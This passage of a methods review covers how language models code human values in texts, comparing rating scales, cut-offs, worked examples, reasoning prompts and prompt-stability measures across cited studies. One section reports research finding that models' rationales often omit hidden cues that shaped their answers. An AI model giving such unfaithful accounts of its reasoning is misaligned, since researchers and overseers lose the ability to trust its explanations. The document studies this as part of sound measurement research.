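The sum runs over the points $k$ of the scale, and $P(k)$ is the probability that the model answers $k$. If a coder rates a reply 2 on Tradition with probability 0.6 and 3 with probability 0.4, its answer is usually 2 but the weighted score is 2.4. The weighted score distinguishes this reply from one that the coder rates 2 with certainty. Weighting changes little when a model almost always gives nearly all the probability to one answer, which is why Llama's scores stayed bunched even after weighting. It also requires access to the probabilities, which providers of closed models often restrict.

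Another remedy is to show the model two texts, ask which expresses the concept more strongly, and derive scores from many comparisons. This produced better measurements than taking the model's most likely rating, but the weighted average generally did as well or better and requires far fewer model calls. With either method, researchers still have to decide how strongly a text must express the concept for it to count as present.

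### Agreement with people on three scales

A researcher might try to choose a scale by finding the one on which models agree best with people. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales from 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. Twelve graduate students and six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, rated 150 items on all three scales, with fractions allowed. The items came in equal numbers from six benchmarks, which cover sentence similarity, toxicity, moral decisions, truthfulness, summaries and general answers.

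They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which equals 1 only if the raters give identical scores. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls when one rater scores everything higher than the other. If people rate three texts 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and a model rates them 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the ordinary correlation is 1, but the ICC is 0.67. The ICC suits this question because a new scale might cause a constant shift like this.

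| Scale | ICC, all items | ICC, moral decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.891 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.843 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.857 |

The models' average ratings agreed most closely with people's average ratings on the 0–5 scale, both overall and on four of the six benchmarks. The 0–100 scale did best on sentence similarity, and the 0–10 scale did best on general answers.

These results modestly support a short scale. The 0–5 scale's lead over 0–100 is small, each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and for two models tested at several randomness settings, 0–100 sometimes tied with or slightly beat 0–5. The poor result for 0–10 may be partly due to the human raters. Agreement among the six male raters was 0.836 on that scale, compared with about 0.90 on the other two, so the human reference was less consistent.

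The moral items, which come from the MoralChoice benchmark, are the closest to values, but the task differs from value coding. Raters saw a dilemma and a decision, such as refusing to kill a wounded enemy soldier who may soon fight again. They scored the answer's quality, including its moral soundness, its reasoning and its fit with widely shared values. A high score therefore means the raters approved of the decision, whether or not the answer appeals to Benevolence, Universalism or Conformity.

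High agreement on one scale also doesn't mean that a researcher can replace that scale with another. The model panel's average scores were highly reliable on each of the three scales (ICC of at least 0.944), but their agreement with the human averages ranged from 0.805 to 0.853. If every model scored texts 0.1 higher on one scale than on another, the models would agree with one another equally well on both, but a comparison between the scales would show an increase that isn't in the texts.

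Testing whether two scales are interchangeable requires comparing the same coder's scores for the same texts on both. Li and colleagues did this for each model across the three scales. The average ICC was 0.958 for moral decisions, so those ratings were fairly stable across scales in this study. It was 0.740 for general answers, and only 0.479 for Mistral-7B. Even with an ICC close to 1, categories may be unstable if many texts lie near a cut-off.

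### Ratings of 19 values in social media posts

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used numerical ratings of the values in posts to reorder people's Twitter feeds. GPT-4o rated each post for all 19 of Schwartz's values on a scale from 0 to 6. The prompt defined each value and gave two worked examples. It described 0 as not reflecting the value at all, 1 as reflecting it "a little bit" and 6 as reflecting it strongly, but did not describe 2 to 5.

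The researchers gave a rating of 0 both to posts unrelated to a value and to posts that contradict it. A post about football and a post attacking a religious custom could both get 0 for Tradition. This suits a feed meant to show more posts that support Tradition, but not a study of how much people talk about Tradition or one that needs to distinguish opposition from silence.

To rank the posts, the researchers multiplied each rating by a weight the user chose and added up the results. A post rated 6 for a value therefore counts six times as much as a post rated 1. This treats the ratings as exact quantities, although the prompt never defines "strongly" as six times "a little bit". If GPT-4o's ratings bunch in the way Licht and colleagues describe, the bunching will carry over into the ranking.

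The researchers checked the ratings on about 4,500 posts that at least four people had rated. On average, GPT-4o's rating differed from the mean human rating by 0.95 points, while an individual person's rating differed from the mean of the others by 1.07 points.

| Value | Average error, GPT-4o | Average error, one person |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Caring | 1.31 | 1.62 |
| Societal security | 0.96 | 1.10 |
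| Personal security | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Achievement | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| All 19 values | 0.95 | 1.07 |

On most values, GPT-4o was at least as close to the human consensus as a single person was. Unlike most of the evidence on scales, this result concerns values directly. But average error is a weak test when a value is rare. If people rate most posts 0 for personal security, a coder that rated every post 0 would have a small average error but miss every post that expresses the value. The figures also come from a single scale, so they don't show whether GPT-4o would come as close to the consensus on a 1–5 or 0–10 scale.

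An experiment with 141 participants provides a second check on the ratings. Participants saw their ordinary feed beside one ranked by GPT-4o's ratings for a single value, and tried to say which feed contained more of that value. They chose the value-ranked feed 76.1% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The success rate ranged from 47.1% for interpersonal conformity to 100% for preservation of nature. Since the ranked feed showed only the top 20 of roughly 270 posts, the experiment mostly tests whether high ratings are meaningful, and provides little evidence about whether a post rated 1 expresses the value at all.

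### Where "present" begins

A study that wants to report how common a value is has to choose the lowest rating that counts as present. If $c$ is this cut-off and $r_i$ is the rating of text $i$, the value's prevalence is

$$p(c) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[r_i \geq c\right]$$

GPT-4o rated most tweets 0 for any given value, but with a cut-off of 1, it found at least one value in 94.4% of 212,663 tweets. That cut-off counts even the faintest trace of a value, and each tweet was rated on 19 values. Many of the counted tweets may contain only a "little bit" of a value, so the figure does not mean that nearly all tweets are about values.

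Jahanbakhsh and colleagues publish the full ratings of five tweets, which show how much the counts can depend on the cut-off. One tweet is a manager's account of becoming a vice-president at Amazon, and another praises a new Tesla computing centre. The table gives the number of tweets with Achievement, with Face (Schwartz's name for protecting one's public image) and with any of the 19 values.

| Lowest rating counted as present | Face | Achievement | Any value |
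|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 2 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 3 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| 4 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Face is more common than Achievement at a cut-off of 1, but raising the cut-off to 3 removes Face entirely, because GPT-4o rated it only 1 or 2. Achievement remains in two tweets, with ratings of 5 and 6. Five illustrative tweets can't show how often such reversals happen, but they show that a cut-off can affect some values much more than others. Raising the cut-off lowers the counts most for values that usually appear faintly, in the background of a text about something else.

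Cut-offs don't transfer neatly between scales either. *Labels have Human Values* counts a value as present from 4 on a scale of 1 to 5, which is 0.75 after normalisation. The matching point on a scale of 0 to 6 is 4.5, so a researcher whose coder gives only whole numbers would have to choose between 4 and 5. If the coder's scores cluster at a few points, moving the cut-off may change nothing over much of the scale but change the count greatly at a single step. For the model that rated most advertisements 1 or 8, any cut-off from 2 to 8 would give a similar count, but a cut-off of 9 would exclude most of the advertisements it rated as negative.

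Reporting the average rating avoids a cut-off but can hide how the ratings are distributed. An average of 0.3 for Tradition on a scale from 0 to 6 could mean that 5% of replies express it as strongly as possible, or that 30% contain a trace of it. Reporting how many replies received each rating distinguishes the two cases.

If a study needs a yes-or-no code, the researcher can have people judge whether each value is present in a sample of the texts, then choose the rating cut-off that best reproduces their answers. The cut-off may have to differ between values, since a 2 for Tradition may not be as strong as a 2 for Caring. The researcher should then test it on texts that were not used to choose it. Asking the model directly whether the value is present is simpler, but the model then applies its own cut-off, which the researcher cannot see or adjust.

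## Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning in the prompt

Worked examples, also called demonstrations or few-shot examples, may change which texts a model codes as expressing a value, though a researcher can't see the threshold the model applies.

A coder can learn several things from such an example, and the researcher may intend only one of them. The simplest is the form of the answer. In Mishra and colleagues' experiments on political texts, Mistral-7B's answers matched no label for 5.6% of manifesto sentences when the prompt contained only the codebook, and for 2.9% when it also contained examples. But when the prompt contained examples and no list of labels, 16.4% of the answers matched no label. A set of eight examples included only about four of the 49 labels on average, so the model probably made up some of the rest.

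Examples can show where a category ends, which is what most researchers want from them. They can also suggest how common a label is. If five of six examples are coded Benevolence, a coder may treat Benevolence as the usual answer. If an example has a wrong code, or a code from an older version of the codebook, the coder may learn the mistake.

### Redrawing the line between Benevolence and Tradition

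The reply about the promotion ("your father needs you, and he has always relied on the family") gives two reasons, a relative's need and a family custom. Suppose the researcher adds an example to the prompt that gives the same two reasons: "Spend the holiday at your grandmother's; she would be lonely, and the family has always gathered there." If the example is coded as Benevolence, a coder will probably code the reply about the father the same way, but if it is coded as Tradition, the coder has good reason to switch to Tradition, even though neither definition has changed.

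The code alone doesn't show which feature of the example matters. From the Benevolence code, a coder could infer that need outweighs custom, that the first reason mentioned determines the code, or that advice about elderly relatives is always Benevolence. Further examples that differ in only one respect narrow down these possibilities.

| Worked example | Code | Rule it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "Spend the holiday at your grandmother's; she would be lonely, and the family has always gathered there." | Benevolence | Custom outweighs need |
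| "Spend the holiday at your grandmother's; the family has always gathered there, and she would be lonely." | Benevolence | The reason mentioned first decides |
| "Spend the holiday at your grandmother's; the family has always gathered there." | Tradition | Advice about elderly relatives is always Benevolence |

A careful reader would use the examples this way, but a model may not. The best evidence on how models use them comes from political coding.

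### Examples similar to the text

Mishra and colleagues gave the model different examples for each text. A program converted the texts into lists of numbers that reflect their meaning, found the human-coded texts closest to the new one, and put 8 to 20 of them in the prompt. The table gives weighted F1 on the test texts. The last column gives the score from choosing the most common code among the same examples, without a language model.

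| Model and dataset | Codebook only | Codebook and examples | Most common code among the examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, manifestos | 0.404 | 0.551 | 0.515 |
| Mistral-7B, US protests | 0.658 | 0.677 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-7B, violence in Pakistan | 0.548 | 0.774 | 0.760 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, manifestos | 0.485 | 0.570 | 0.515 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, US protests | 0.652 | 0.639 | 0.649 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, violence in Pakistan | 0.704 | 0.806 | 0.760 |

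The examples helped a lot on the manifestos and the Pakistani reports, but most of Mistral's improvement there required no understanding of the codebook. Copying the most common code recovered 74–75% of the gain on the manifestos and 88–93% on the Pakistani reports, across the development and test texts. For Llama-3.3-70B, copying recovered only about 35% of the gain on the manifesto test texts and 55% on the Pakistani ones. The larger model already coded better from the codebook without examples, so copying improved its results less.

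One manifesto sentence reads "As the economy improves, Plaid Cymru believes that everyone should benefit." The human code is market regulation, but Mistral answered economic growth. The closest example in the prompt, about wanting a successful economy for Wales, was coded economic growth, and only the fourth-closest had the correct code.

The models were most useful when the examples disagreed. When all the examples for a manifesto sentence had the same code, copying that code was right 93.8% of the time and Mistral was right 83.1% of the time. On the quarter of sentences where the two leading codes had the most similar support, Mistral was right 47.6% of the time and copying a code from the examples was right 28.9% of the time.

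Similar examples have two drawbacks that would matter for coding values. First, they can leave out rare categories. For protest reports in the rare category "demonstration", the examples included the correct code only 12% of the time. Llama's macro-F1, which counts every category equally, fell from 0.480 to 0.411 on the protest reports when the researchers added examples to the codebook. The same could happen with a value that few texts express, such as Hedonism. Second, the gains depend on where the examples come from. Mistral's score fell from 0.551 to 0.483 when the researchers excluded examples from the same manifesto as the sentence, so old examples would probably help less with a new source.

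Random examples did worse than similar ones for both models on all three datasets. For Mistral, they also did slightly worse than no examples on the manifestos (0.396) and clearly worse on the protests (0.615), but they beat the codebook alone on the Pakistani reports (0.635).

### Examples with swapped codes

Mishra and colleagues tested whether the labels in the examples matter, or only the texts, by swapping two labels and changing nothing else. They swapped welfare with environmentalism for the manifestos, protest with rally for the US reports, and assassination with terrorism for the Pakistani reports. They then took the texts to which the model had originally given one of the two labels and counted how many moved to the other.

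| Dataset | Mistral-7B, examples only (%) | Mistral-7B, with codebook (%) | Llama-3.3-70B, examples only (%) | Llama-3.3-70B, with codebook (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifestos | 45 | 26 | 71 | 9 |
| US protests | 64 | 44 | 69 | 20 |
| Violence in Pakistan | 70 | 65 | 89 | 79 |

The codebook still had the correct definitions, which partly kept the codes from following the examples. They did so almost completely for Llama on the manifestos, but most of the codes for the Pakistani reports followed the examples anyway. This may be because the labels in the Pakistani examples were more uniform. The most common label made up 76% of those examples on average, compared with 53% for the manifestos.

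Examples can also help a model follow a changed definition. In the earlier swap test, models rarely followed definitions attached to unfamiliar labels. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new label but left the examples with their old codes, Mistral scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against the new pairing. After they recoded the examples to match, it scored between 0.49 and 0.70. A team that narrows its definition of Tradition to exclude family customs therefore has to recode its examples too. Otherwise the prompt contains both versions of the concept, and the model may apply the old one.

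### The same examples for every text

Most projects use one fixed set of examples, so some new texts won't resemble any of them. In *Magic Words or Methodical Work?*, McLaren, Cross and colleagues (2026) tested fixed sets with six open models on four political tasks. The models rated how far speakers in the EU's Council approved of a proposal, judged whether sentences from the European Parliament present the effects of climate change as near or distant, classified the tone of economic news, and sorted New Zealand speeches by topic. The researchers took the examples from the codebooks and didn't revise them after seeing the models' answers.

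Adding the examples raised average F1 by about 0.05 for DeepSeek R1, but lowered it by about 0.04 for GPT OSS and about 0.03 for Qwen 3, which had been the two best models without examples. This fits Çelebi and Penczynski's finding that examples add less when a model can already code well from the rest of the prompt, though that finding doesn't explain why the examples lowered the two models' scores.

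DeepSeek R1 had the largest gain, from 0.39 to 0.68 on the climate sentences. The size of this gain is less certain than it looks, because a small number of sentences had a large influence on the score. The score averages over all the questions, but only about 110 of the 1,037 sentences mention any effects of climate change, and only about 45 of those are specific enough for the question of nearness to apply.

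### Reasoning, explaining and built-in reasoning

In a reasoning instruction, or chain-of-thought prompt, researchers ask the model to work through the text before giving a code, so what it writes can influence the code. Researchers can also ask the model to explain its code. An explanation given after the code, as in the study by Chetvergov and colleagues, can't change it, but asking for the explanation first may work much like a reasoning instruction.

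Some models also have a built-in reasoning mode, meaning their developers trained them to write intermediate steps before they answer, whatever the prompt asks for. Researchers can set how much reasoning some of these models do. In the study by Jo and colleagues, changing this setting made only a small difference to how stable ratings were across scales.

McLaren and colleagues compared a standard prompt with one that ended in a reasoning instruction and one that began by calling the model an expert political scientist. All three contained worked examples. Averaged over the models, neither addition changed F1 much, but some individual scores rose or fell a lot. With the reasoning instruction, Llama 3.1 improved from 0.57 to 0.64 on the climate sentences, while DeepSeek R1 fell from 0.71 to 0.47 on the economic news. The expert role reduced Llama 3.1's score on the climate sentences to 0.23.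 The models ran at their default randomness settings, which could explain some of the smaller differences but hardly these.

The instruction to reason step by step was roughly redundant for Qwen 3, which already reasons before it answers, and its scores barely changed. GPT OSS also has built-in reasoning, but it improved slightly on average. DeepSeek R1 is another such model, and McLaren and colleagues suggest that its extended reasoning on the economic news may have led it to second-guess correct first judgements.

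Their results also allow a rough test of built-in reasoning. The 70B version of DeepSeek R1 is a Llama model that its developers trained further on samples of reasoning. Without examples or a reasoning instruction in the prompt, it did best of the six models on the economic news, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 of the same size did best on approval. The reasoning model used about twenty times as much energy. The two models may differ in other ways too, but reasoning didn't help on every task.

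### Explanations that made little difference

Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, varied the prompt for a task in which the model marks errors in computer-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports. Their basic prompt contained the guidelines for human annotators and required the model to write a reason for each marked passage before naming the passage and the type of error. They compared this prompt with four others on 84 texts. The table gives the F1 scores.

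| Prompt | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Without reasons | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| With a reasoning instruction | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| With five worked examples | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Without detailed guidelines | 0.11 | 0.20 |

Dropping the reasons made almost no difference, while dropping the guidelines lowered both scores. With the reasoning instruction, Llama marked 0.8 passages per text instead of 2.4. Kasner and colleagues say it tended to "overthink" and left errors unmarked when it could find an argument against them. This was a small preliminary test on a task far from value coding, but a model that similarly argued against doubtful cases would find fewer values in the same texts. That might improve the coding of a model that finds values too readily, as GPT-4 did on the Russian social media posts, but make a cautious model miss more.

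Examples affected the number of marked passages too. DeepSeek-R1 marked 1.0 per text with the basic prompt and 1.4 with five examples.

### Measuring each part of the prompt

Comparing a few complete prompts can't show how much each part contributes. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, switched six prompt components on and off in every combination, which gives $2^6 = 64$ prompts. With each prompt, seven open models coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, answering yes or no for concepts such as negative campaigning, climate security and moral rhetoric.

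They then fitted a regression that can be written as

$$a_{ipm} = \sum_{j=1}^{6}\beta_j x_{jp} + \gamma \log L_i + \mu_{s(i)} + \nu_m + \varepsilon_{ipm}$$

Here $a_{ipm}$ is the share of three human coders who gave text $i$ the same code as model $m$ under prompt $p$. The variable $x_{jp}$ is 1 if the prompt contains component $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $L_i$ is the length of the text. The terms $\mu$ and $\nu$ allow for differences between studies and between models, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. Each coefficient $\beta_j$ estimates how much agreement changes when a researcher adds component $j$, averaged over all combinations of the other components.

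| Component | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Classification rules | +0.031 |
| Label wording | +0.016 |
| Role for the model | +0.013 |
| Reasoning instruction | +0.006 |
| Definition of the concept | +0.006 |
| Description of the study and its data | +0.003 |

The reasoning instruction raised agreement with a human coder by about 0.6 percentage points. Explicit rules about what counts as yes and no raised it by about five times as much.

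The rules repeated much of what the definitions said, so removing a definition alone removed little information. For climate security, for example, the definition was climate change "framed as an international security threat", and the rule for yes listed security, conflict and instability. The small coefficient for definitions is therefore compatible with the evidence that definitions can change many codes. The coefficients are also averages, so a reasoning instruction could help one model and harm another, as McLaren and colleagues found, and still have a coefficient near zero.

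### Why reasoning may not improve moral coding

Telling a model to reason might do little because its reasoning starts from its existing understanding of the categories. Chochlakis, Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) tested this on moral foundations and emotions in *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*. The moral categories were care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, and a text could have several. For each worked example, an expert wrote a short line of reasoning connecting the text to its labels. Six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families coded 100 texts from each dataset with and without this reasoning in the examples.

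The reasoning worked no better than plain examples on moral foundations. On emotions, it greatly improved the smallest model's results but hardly changed those of the best models.

The researchers then replaced the reasoning and labels in the examples with random ones unrelated to the texts. The larger models' codes with proper examples were closer to their codes with random examples than to the human labels. If the models had relied on the examples, the random ones should have changed their codes a great deal. Chochlakis and colleagues conclude that the larger models reason about morality and emotion in their own way, which the prompt hardly changes.

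The random examples show that a model can produce nearly the same moral codes without any useful guidance from its examples. This need not contradict the swap experiments, where changing the codes in the examples changed most of the models' codes on the Pakistani reports. Mishra and colleagues used examples similar to the text and exchanged two labels consistently, so the examples still contained a pattern to follow. Random labels contain no such pattern, so it is reasonable for a model to ignore them. The models are now old and each test set was small, so newer models might make better use of an expert's reasoning.

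### Small tests on values

There is little evidence on values themselves. Gorter (2024), in *Leveraging LLMs for subjective value detection in argument statements*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared three ways of prompting Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) to choose one of 54 values. The statements were about energy policy and came from residents of a Dutch municipality. The first version gave only instructions, and the second included three worked examples. In the third, the model first reasoned about which values might fit, then chose one in response to a second prompt containing that reasoning.

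| Prompt | Weighted F1 | Correct codes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 0.567 | 59.7 |
| Three worked examples | 0.587 | 61.0 |
| Reasoning first | 0.594 | 60.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning had the highest F1, but worked examples produced the largest share of correct codes (the thesis reports this as weighted recall, which is equivalent when each text has one code). The highest and lowest shares differ by less than one of the 50 test statements, so these results don't show that either method works better than plain instructions.

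The reference codes are also unreliable. Five computer science students annotated the statements, and their agreement was barely above chance (kappa = 0.0144). Together they found almost 11 different values in a typical statement. Gorter used the value with the most votes and broke ties at random, so some of the answers counted as model errors may be values that one or more students chose.

When coders disagree this much, a researcher could try to reproduce one person's codes instead of a consensus. In *Taking a SEAT*, Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025) gave a model one person's annotations of texts for sentiment, emotion, argument and topic, and asked which values that person would find in a given text. With all four kinds of annotation and ten texts in the prompt, F1 averaged 0.35 over five people, compared with 0.22 with no information about the person. One kind of annotation alone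 generally didn't help.

The record included the person's annotations of the text being coded, so using this method on a new corpus would require that person to annotate every text first. The survey, number of statements and kappa match those in the thesis, which suggests that both studies rely on the same five annotators. The two studies therefore shouldn't count as independent evidence.

Gorter had tried a more direct method, giving the model 30 statements with one annotator's value codes and asking it to predict that annotator's codes for the other 20. Scores peaked at around 0.4 and were unstable, ranging from 0.111 to 0.188 over five runs for one annotator. In a study that measures a concept, predicting one annotator's codes well could be a drawback. If one person codes all the worked examples, the model may learn that person's habits along with the codebook's rules, and agreement with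 that person will then overstate how well the codes fit the concept.

### Does a rationale show which rule the coder applied?

Researchers often ask for a rationale to check how the coder reached its code. Suppose a coder codes the reply about the father as Benevolence and writes, "The main reason is the father's need, and the codebook places need above custom." The rationale is sensible and cites a real rule, but the coder might have chosen the same code without that rule, because of a similar worked example or the everyday meaning of "benevolence".

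Researchers call a rationale faithful if it truthfully represents how the model reached its answer. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for faithfulness, treats it as separate from correctness, so a faithful rationale can contain mistakes. A rationale can also be persuasive without being faithful.

There is good evidence that rationales can omit what influenced an answer. According to *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues in the prompt that did not appear in their reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that the reasoning of newer reasoning models also seldom included hints that had clearly influenced their answers, so longer reasoning is not necessarily complete.

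The random examples used by Chochlakis and colleagues provide a more direct test for moral coding. Two experts judged whether a GPT-4o model's reasoning was plausible and relevant to the text, and whether the labels followed from it. On moral foundations, 99% of the reasoning was reasonable with proper examples, and the labels followed from it in 87% of cases. With random examples, 81% of the reasoning was reasonable, but the labels followed from it in only 48% of cases. On emotions, 89% of the reasoning was reasonable with random examples, and the labels followed from it in 94% of cases. The reasoning alone would have given a reader little reason to suspect that the examples were random, though on the moral texts, comparing it with the labels would have revealed a problem.

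Rationales can still be useful without being faithful. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a study of classroom talk, found that the language of a rationale helps predict whether the code is correct, which can help researchers choose which codes to check by hand. It also warns that wrong rationales come to resemble correct ones as models write more fluently, so the method may become less reliable.

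To find out whether a rule mattered, a researcher has to change it and see whether the code changes. Mamaev and colleagues did this for the protest outside a high school by varying the required number of people, and the codes changed with it. The reason the models gave matches this result, which is much stronger evidence that the rule mattered than the rationale alone.

For the reply about the father, the researcher could reverse the rule so that custom outranks need, and recode any worked examples to match. If the code changes to Tradition, the rule had an effect. If it stays Benevolence, the rule wasn't decisive, even if the first rationale cited it. This wouldn't prove the coder ignored the rule, because the definition of Benevolence alone might have produced the same code. The researcher could check this by also changing the text, for example to "You might turn down the promotion; the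 eldest child in your family has always stayed in the village." If the coder still answers Benevolence when the reply no longer mentions anyone's need, it must be relying on something other than the reason it gave.

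## Agreement across prompts compared with human disagreement

Rewording a prompt should not change a model's codes unless it changes the coding rules. Prompt stability is how closely one model's codes for the same texts agree across several prompts meant to be equivalent. Researchers often compare it to agreement between human coders, counting each prompt as one coder. It is easy to confuse with four other properties.

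| Property | What the researcher compares |
|---|---|
| Prompt stability | One model's codes under several equivalent prompts |
| Repeat-run consistency | One model's codes when the identical prompt runs again |
| Agreement between models | Different models' codes under the same prompt |
| Agreement with people | The model's codes and human codes |
| Validity | The codes and the concept the study means to measure |

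A coder that answered "Security" to every text would be perfectly stable but have no validity. Its codes would stay the same under any rewording and in every repeat run, and it would agree perfectly with any other model that did the same. If Security were the main value in 12 of 100 replies, it would even agree with people on those 12. But it would give advice on the margins of a CV the same code as advice on locking the front door, so its codes would contain no information about the replies.

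### The Prompt Stability Score

Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2026), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measure stability by applying Krippendorff's alpha to prompts instead of people. The researcher writes a prompt, and a separate model called PEGASUS paraphrases it. The sentence that fixes the answer format stays the same in every version. The coder then codes the same texts with each version, and the score is

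$$\alpha_t = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between prompts, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. The subscript $t$ is the paraphrasing model's temperature. The paraphrases stay close to the original at low temperatures, but drift as the temperature rises and can become garbled.

Suppose a model codes ten replies for Security under three prompts. Seven replies get the same code every time, and the other three get one code under two prompts and the opposite code under the third. For each of those three replies, two of the three pairs of prompts produce different codes, so the observed disagreement is (3 × 2/3)/10 = 0.20. If half of the 30 codes are "yes", the chance disagreement is 0.517, and the score is 1 − 0.20/0.517 ≈ 0.61.

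Alpha is undefined for the coder that always answers "Security", because its observed disagreement and chance disagreement are both zero, and calculating alpha requires dividing the first by the second. A researcher therefore needs to look at the codes as well as alpha.

Barrie and colleagues calculated a second score, for repeat-run consistency, by treating 30 runs of an unchanged prompt as 30 coders. For both scores, they used 0.8 as a rough benchmark from human coding, not as a pass mark. They tested GPT-3.5 on six datasets with two coding tasks each.

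| Texts | The two tasks |
|---|---|
| Tweets by US senators | Author's party; populist language or not |
| British party manifestos | Left or right; ideology from 1 to 10 |
| *New York Times* articles | Tone of all articles; tone of short articles only |
| Tweets about US politics | For or against Trump; the same with "none" as an option |
| British survey answers | Most important issue, from 6 categories; from 12 |
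| Profiles of US voters | Vote for Biden or Trump, from eight facts; from six, without party or ideology |

Agreement was high on most of the twelve outcomes when the same prompt was repeated. But on seven of the twelve, agreement soon fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely when the prompt was paraphrased, even if the paraphrases were close to the original. The seven were the two tasks on attitudes to Trump, the two on tone, the two on the most important issue, and the vote prediction from six facts. Consistent results from repeating one prompt are therefore weak evidence that the results will hold when the prompt is reworded.

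Similar agreement scores can have different causes. On the two issue tasks, the model often failed to answer in the required format, and agreement rose sharply when Barrie and colleagues removed the invalid answers. Removing them hardly helped with the shorter voter profiles, because these contained too little information to predict a vote. On the manifestos, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 was less consistent between runs than GPT-4o, and its agreement fell much faster as the paraphrases differed more from the original prompt.

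None of the twelve outcomes is a value, but the issue tasks are probably the most useful comparison, because agreement was lower with 12 overlapping categories than with 6. Moving from Schwartz's 10 values to his 19 also adds closely related categories, so it might reduce prompt stability in the same way.

### Agreement between pairs of prompts

*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (Liu, 2026) proposes a simpler measure called inter-prompt reliability. For each pair of prompts, it is the share of texts that get the same code under both. Liu reports the mean of these shares and their standard deviation, which shows how much agreement varies from pair to pair.

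Liu wrote 20 prompts for each of two tasks, half formal and half conversational, and tested GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B at temperature 0. In one task, the models sorted 500 questions by the kind of answer they call for, such as a number, a place or a person. GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 54.6% to 80.8% depending on the prompt, and Llama's from 39.2% to 75.6%. On average, GPT-4o mini put about 71% of the questions in the same category under two different prompts.

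In the other task, the models graded 1,200 political statements on a six-step scale of truthfulness. Liu argues that their answers were often wrong but hardly depended on the prompt's wording, and calls this "stubborn consistency". Such models would be a milder case of the coder that always answers "Security", but the evidence is mixed. When close grades counted as partial agreement, agreement was nearly the same for every pair of prompts. When grades had to match exactly, pairs of prompts agreed on only 46% to 71% of the statements.

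The mean of these shares is a better guide to stability than their standard deviation. Liu takes the small standard deviation (0.051 and 0.063 for the two models) as a sign of stability, but it shows only that all pairs of prompts agree about equally often. If every pair agreed on exactly half of the texts, the standard deviation would be zero and the codes would still be very unstable.

Unlike the Prompt Stability Score, Liu's measure for categories doesn't correct for chance, so it can make agreement on rare values look high. Suppose a coder finds Hedonism in two of 100 replies under one prompt and in two different replies under another. The prompts agree on 96% of the replies, but alpha is slightly below zero because they never agree that a reply contains Hedonism. However, Liu's pairwise figures can be used to identify a single odd prompt that causes most of the disagreement, which isn't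 possible with one overall alpha.

### Who decides that two prompts are equivalent?

Both measures depend on the prompts having the same meaning. Barrie and colleagues use a program to paraphrase their prompts and treat the low-temperature paraphrases as equivalent. This stops researchers from choosing only favourable wordings, but the program has no information about the concept. Liu wrote all the prompts alone, which gave more control over their meaning but reflects one person's habits of phrasing. Liu acknowledges that prompts from several researchers might vary more.

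In value coding, small changes of wording can easily change the task. Take three versions of one instruction:

- "Which value does the reply express?"
- "Which value does the reply support?"
- "Which value matters most to the assistant?"

A paraphrasing program could plausibly produce all three prompts, but they differ in meaning. Under a broad codebook, a reply that attacks a family custom may express Tradition without supporting that value, and the last prompt is about the assistant's own values instead of the text. If the codes differ between these prompts, the coder may have correctly followed different instructions. The paraphrase floor has the same weakness, because paraphrases can change the meaning of the instructions.

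Someone who knows the theory therefore has to compare the prompts, preferably before seeing any codes. A researcher who sees the results first may be tempted to call the paraphrase that agrees least with the others "not equivalent" and drop it, which raises the agreement score without making the coder more stable. Barrie and colleagues let users edit or replace paraphrases in their software, and recommend publishing the edited list.

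### Twelve interviews under eight settings

*Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?* (March 2026) measures agreement across prompts in value coding. The texts are 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and the social issues their families face. Six experts, including anthropologists and economists, independently coded the English translations. They chose from 58 specific values, which the researchers grouped into Schwartz's ten. The experts' alpha was 0.389, so they often disagreed about which values stood out.

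Four open models ranked the ten values for each interview, and the researchers compared the top three with the experts' majority choice. They used four prompts:

- The baseline prompt asked for a ranking with explanations.
- A second prompt added a short profile of the interviewee.
- A third added the profile and told the model to stay objective because no value is good or bad.
- A fourth told the model to start from the 58 specific values and work up to the ten.

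Each prompt ran once on whole interviews and once on segments of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), with a further prompt to combine the results. This makes eight settings.

| Coder | Alpha across settings | F1 for the top three | Correlation with expert disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 0.548 | 56.6 | 0.457 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.540 | 52.1 | 0.328 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.393 | 50.3 | 0.379 |
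| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.128 | 24.9 | 0.309 |
| Experts | 0.389 (between experts) | 58.2 | – |

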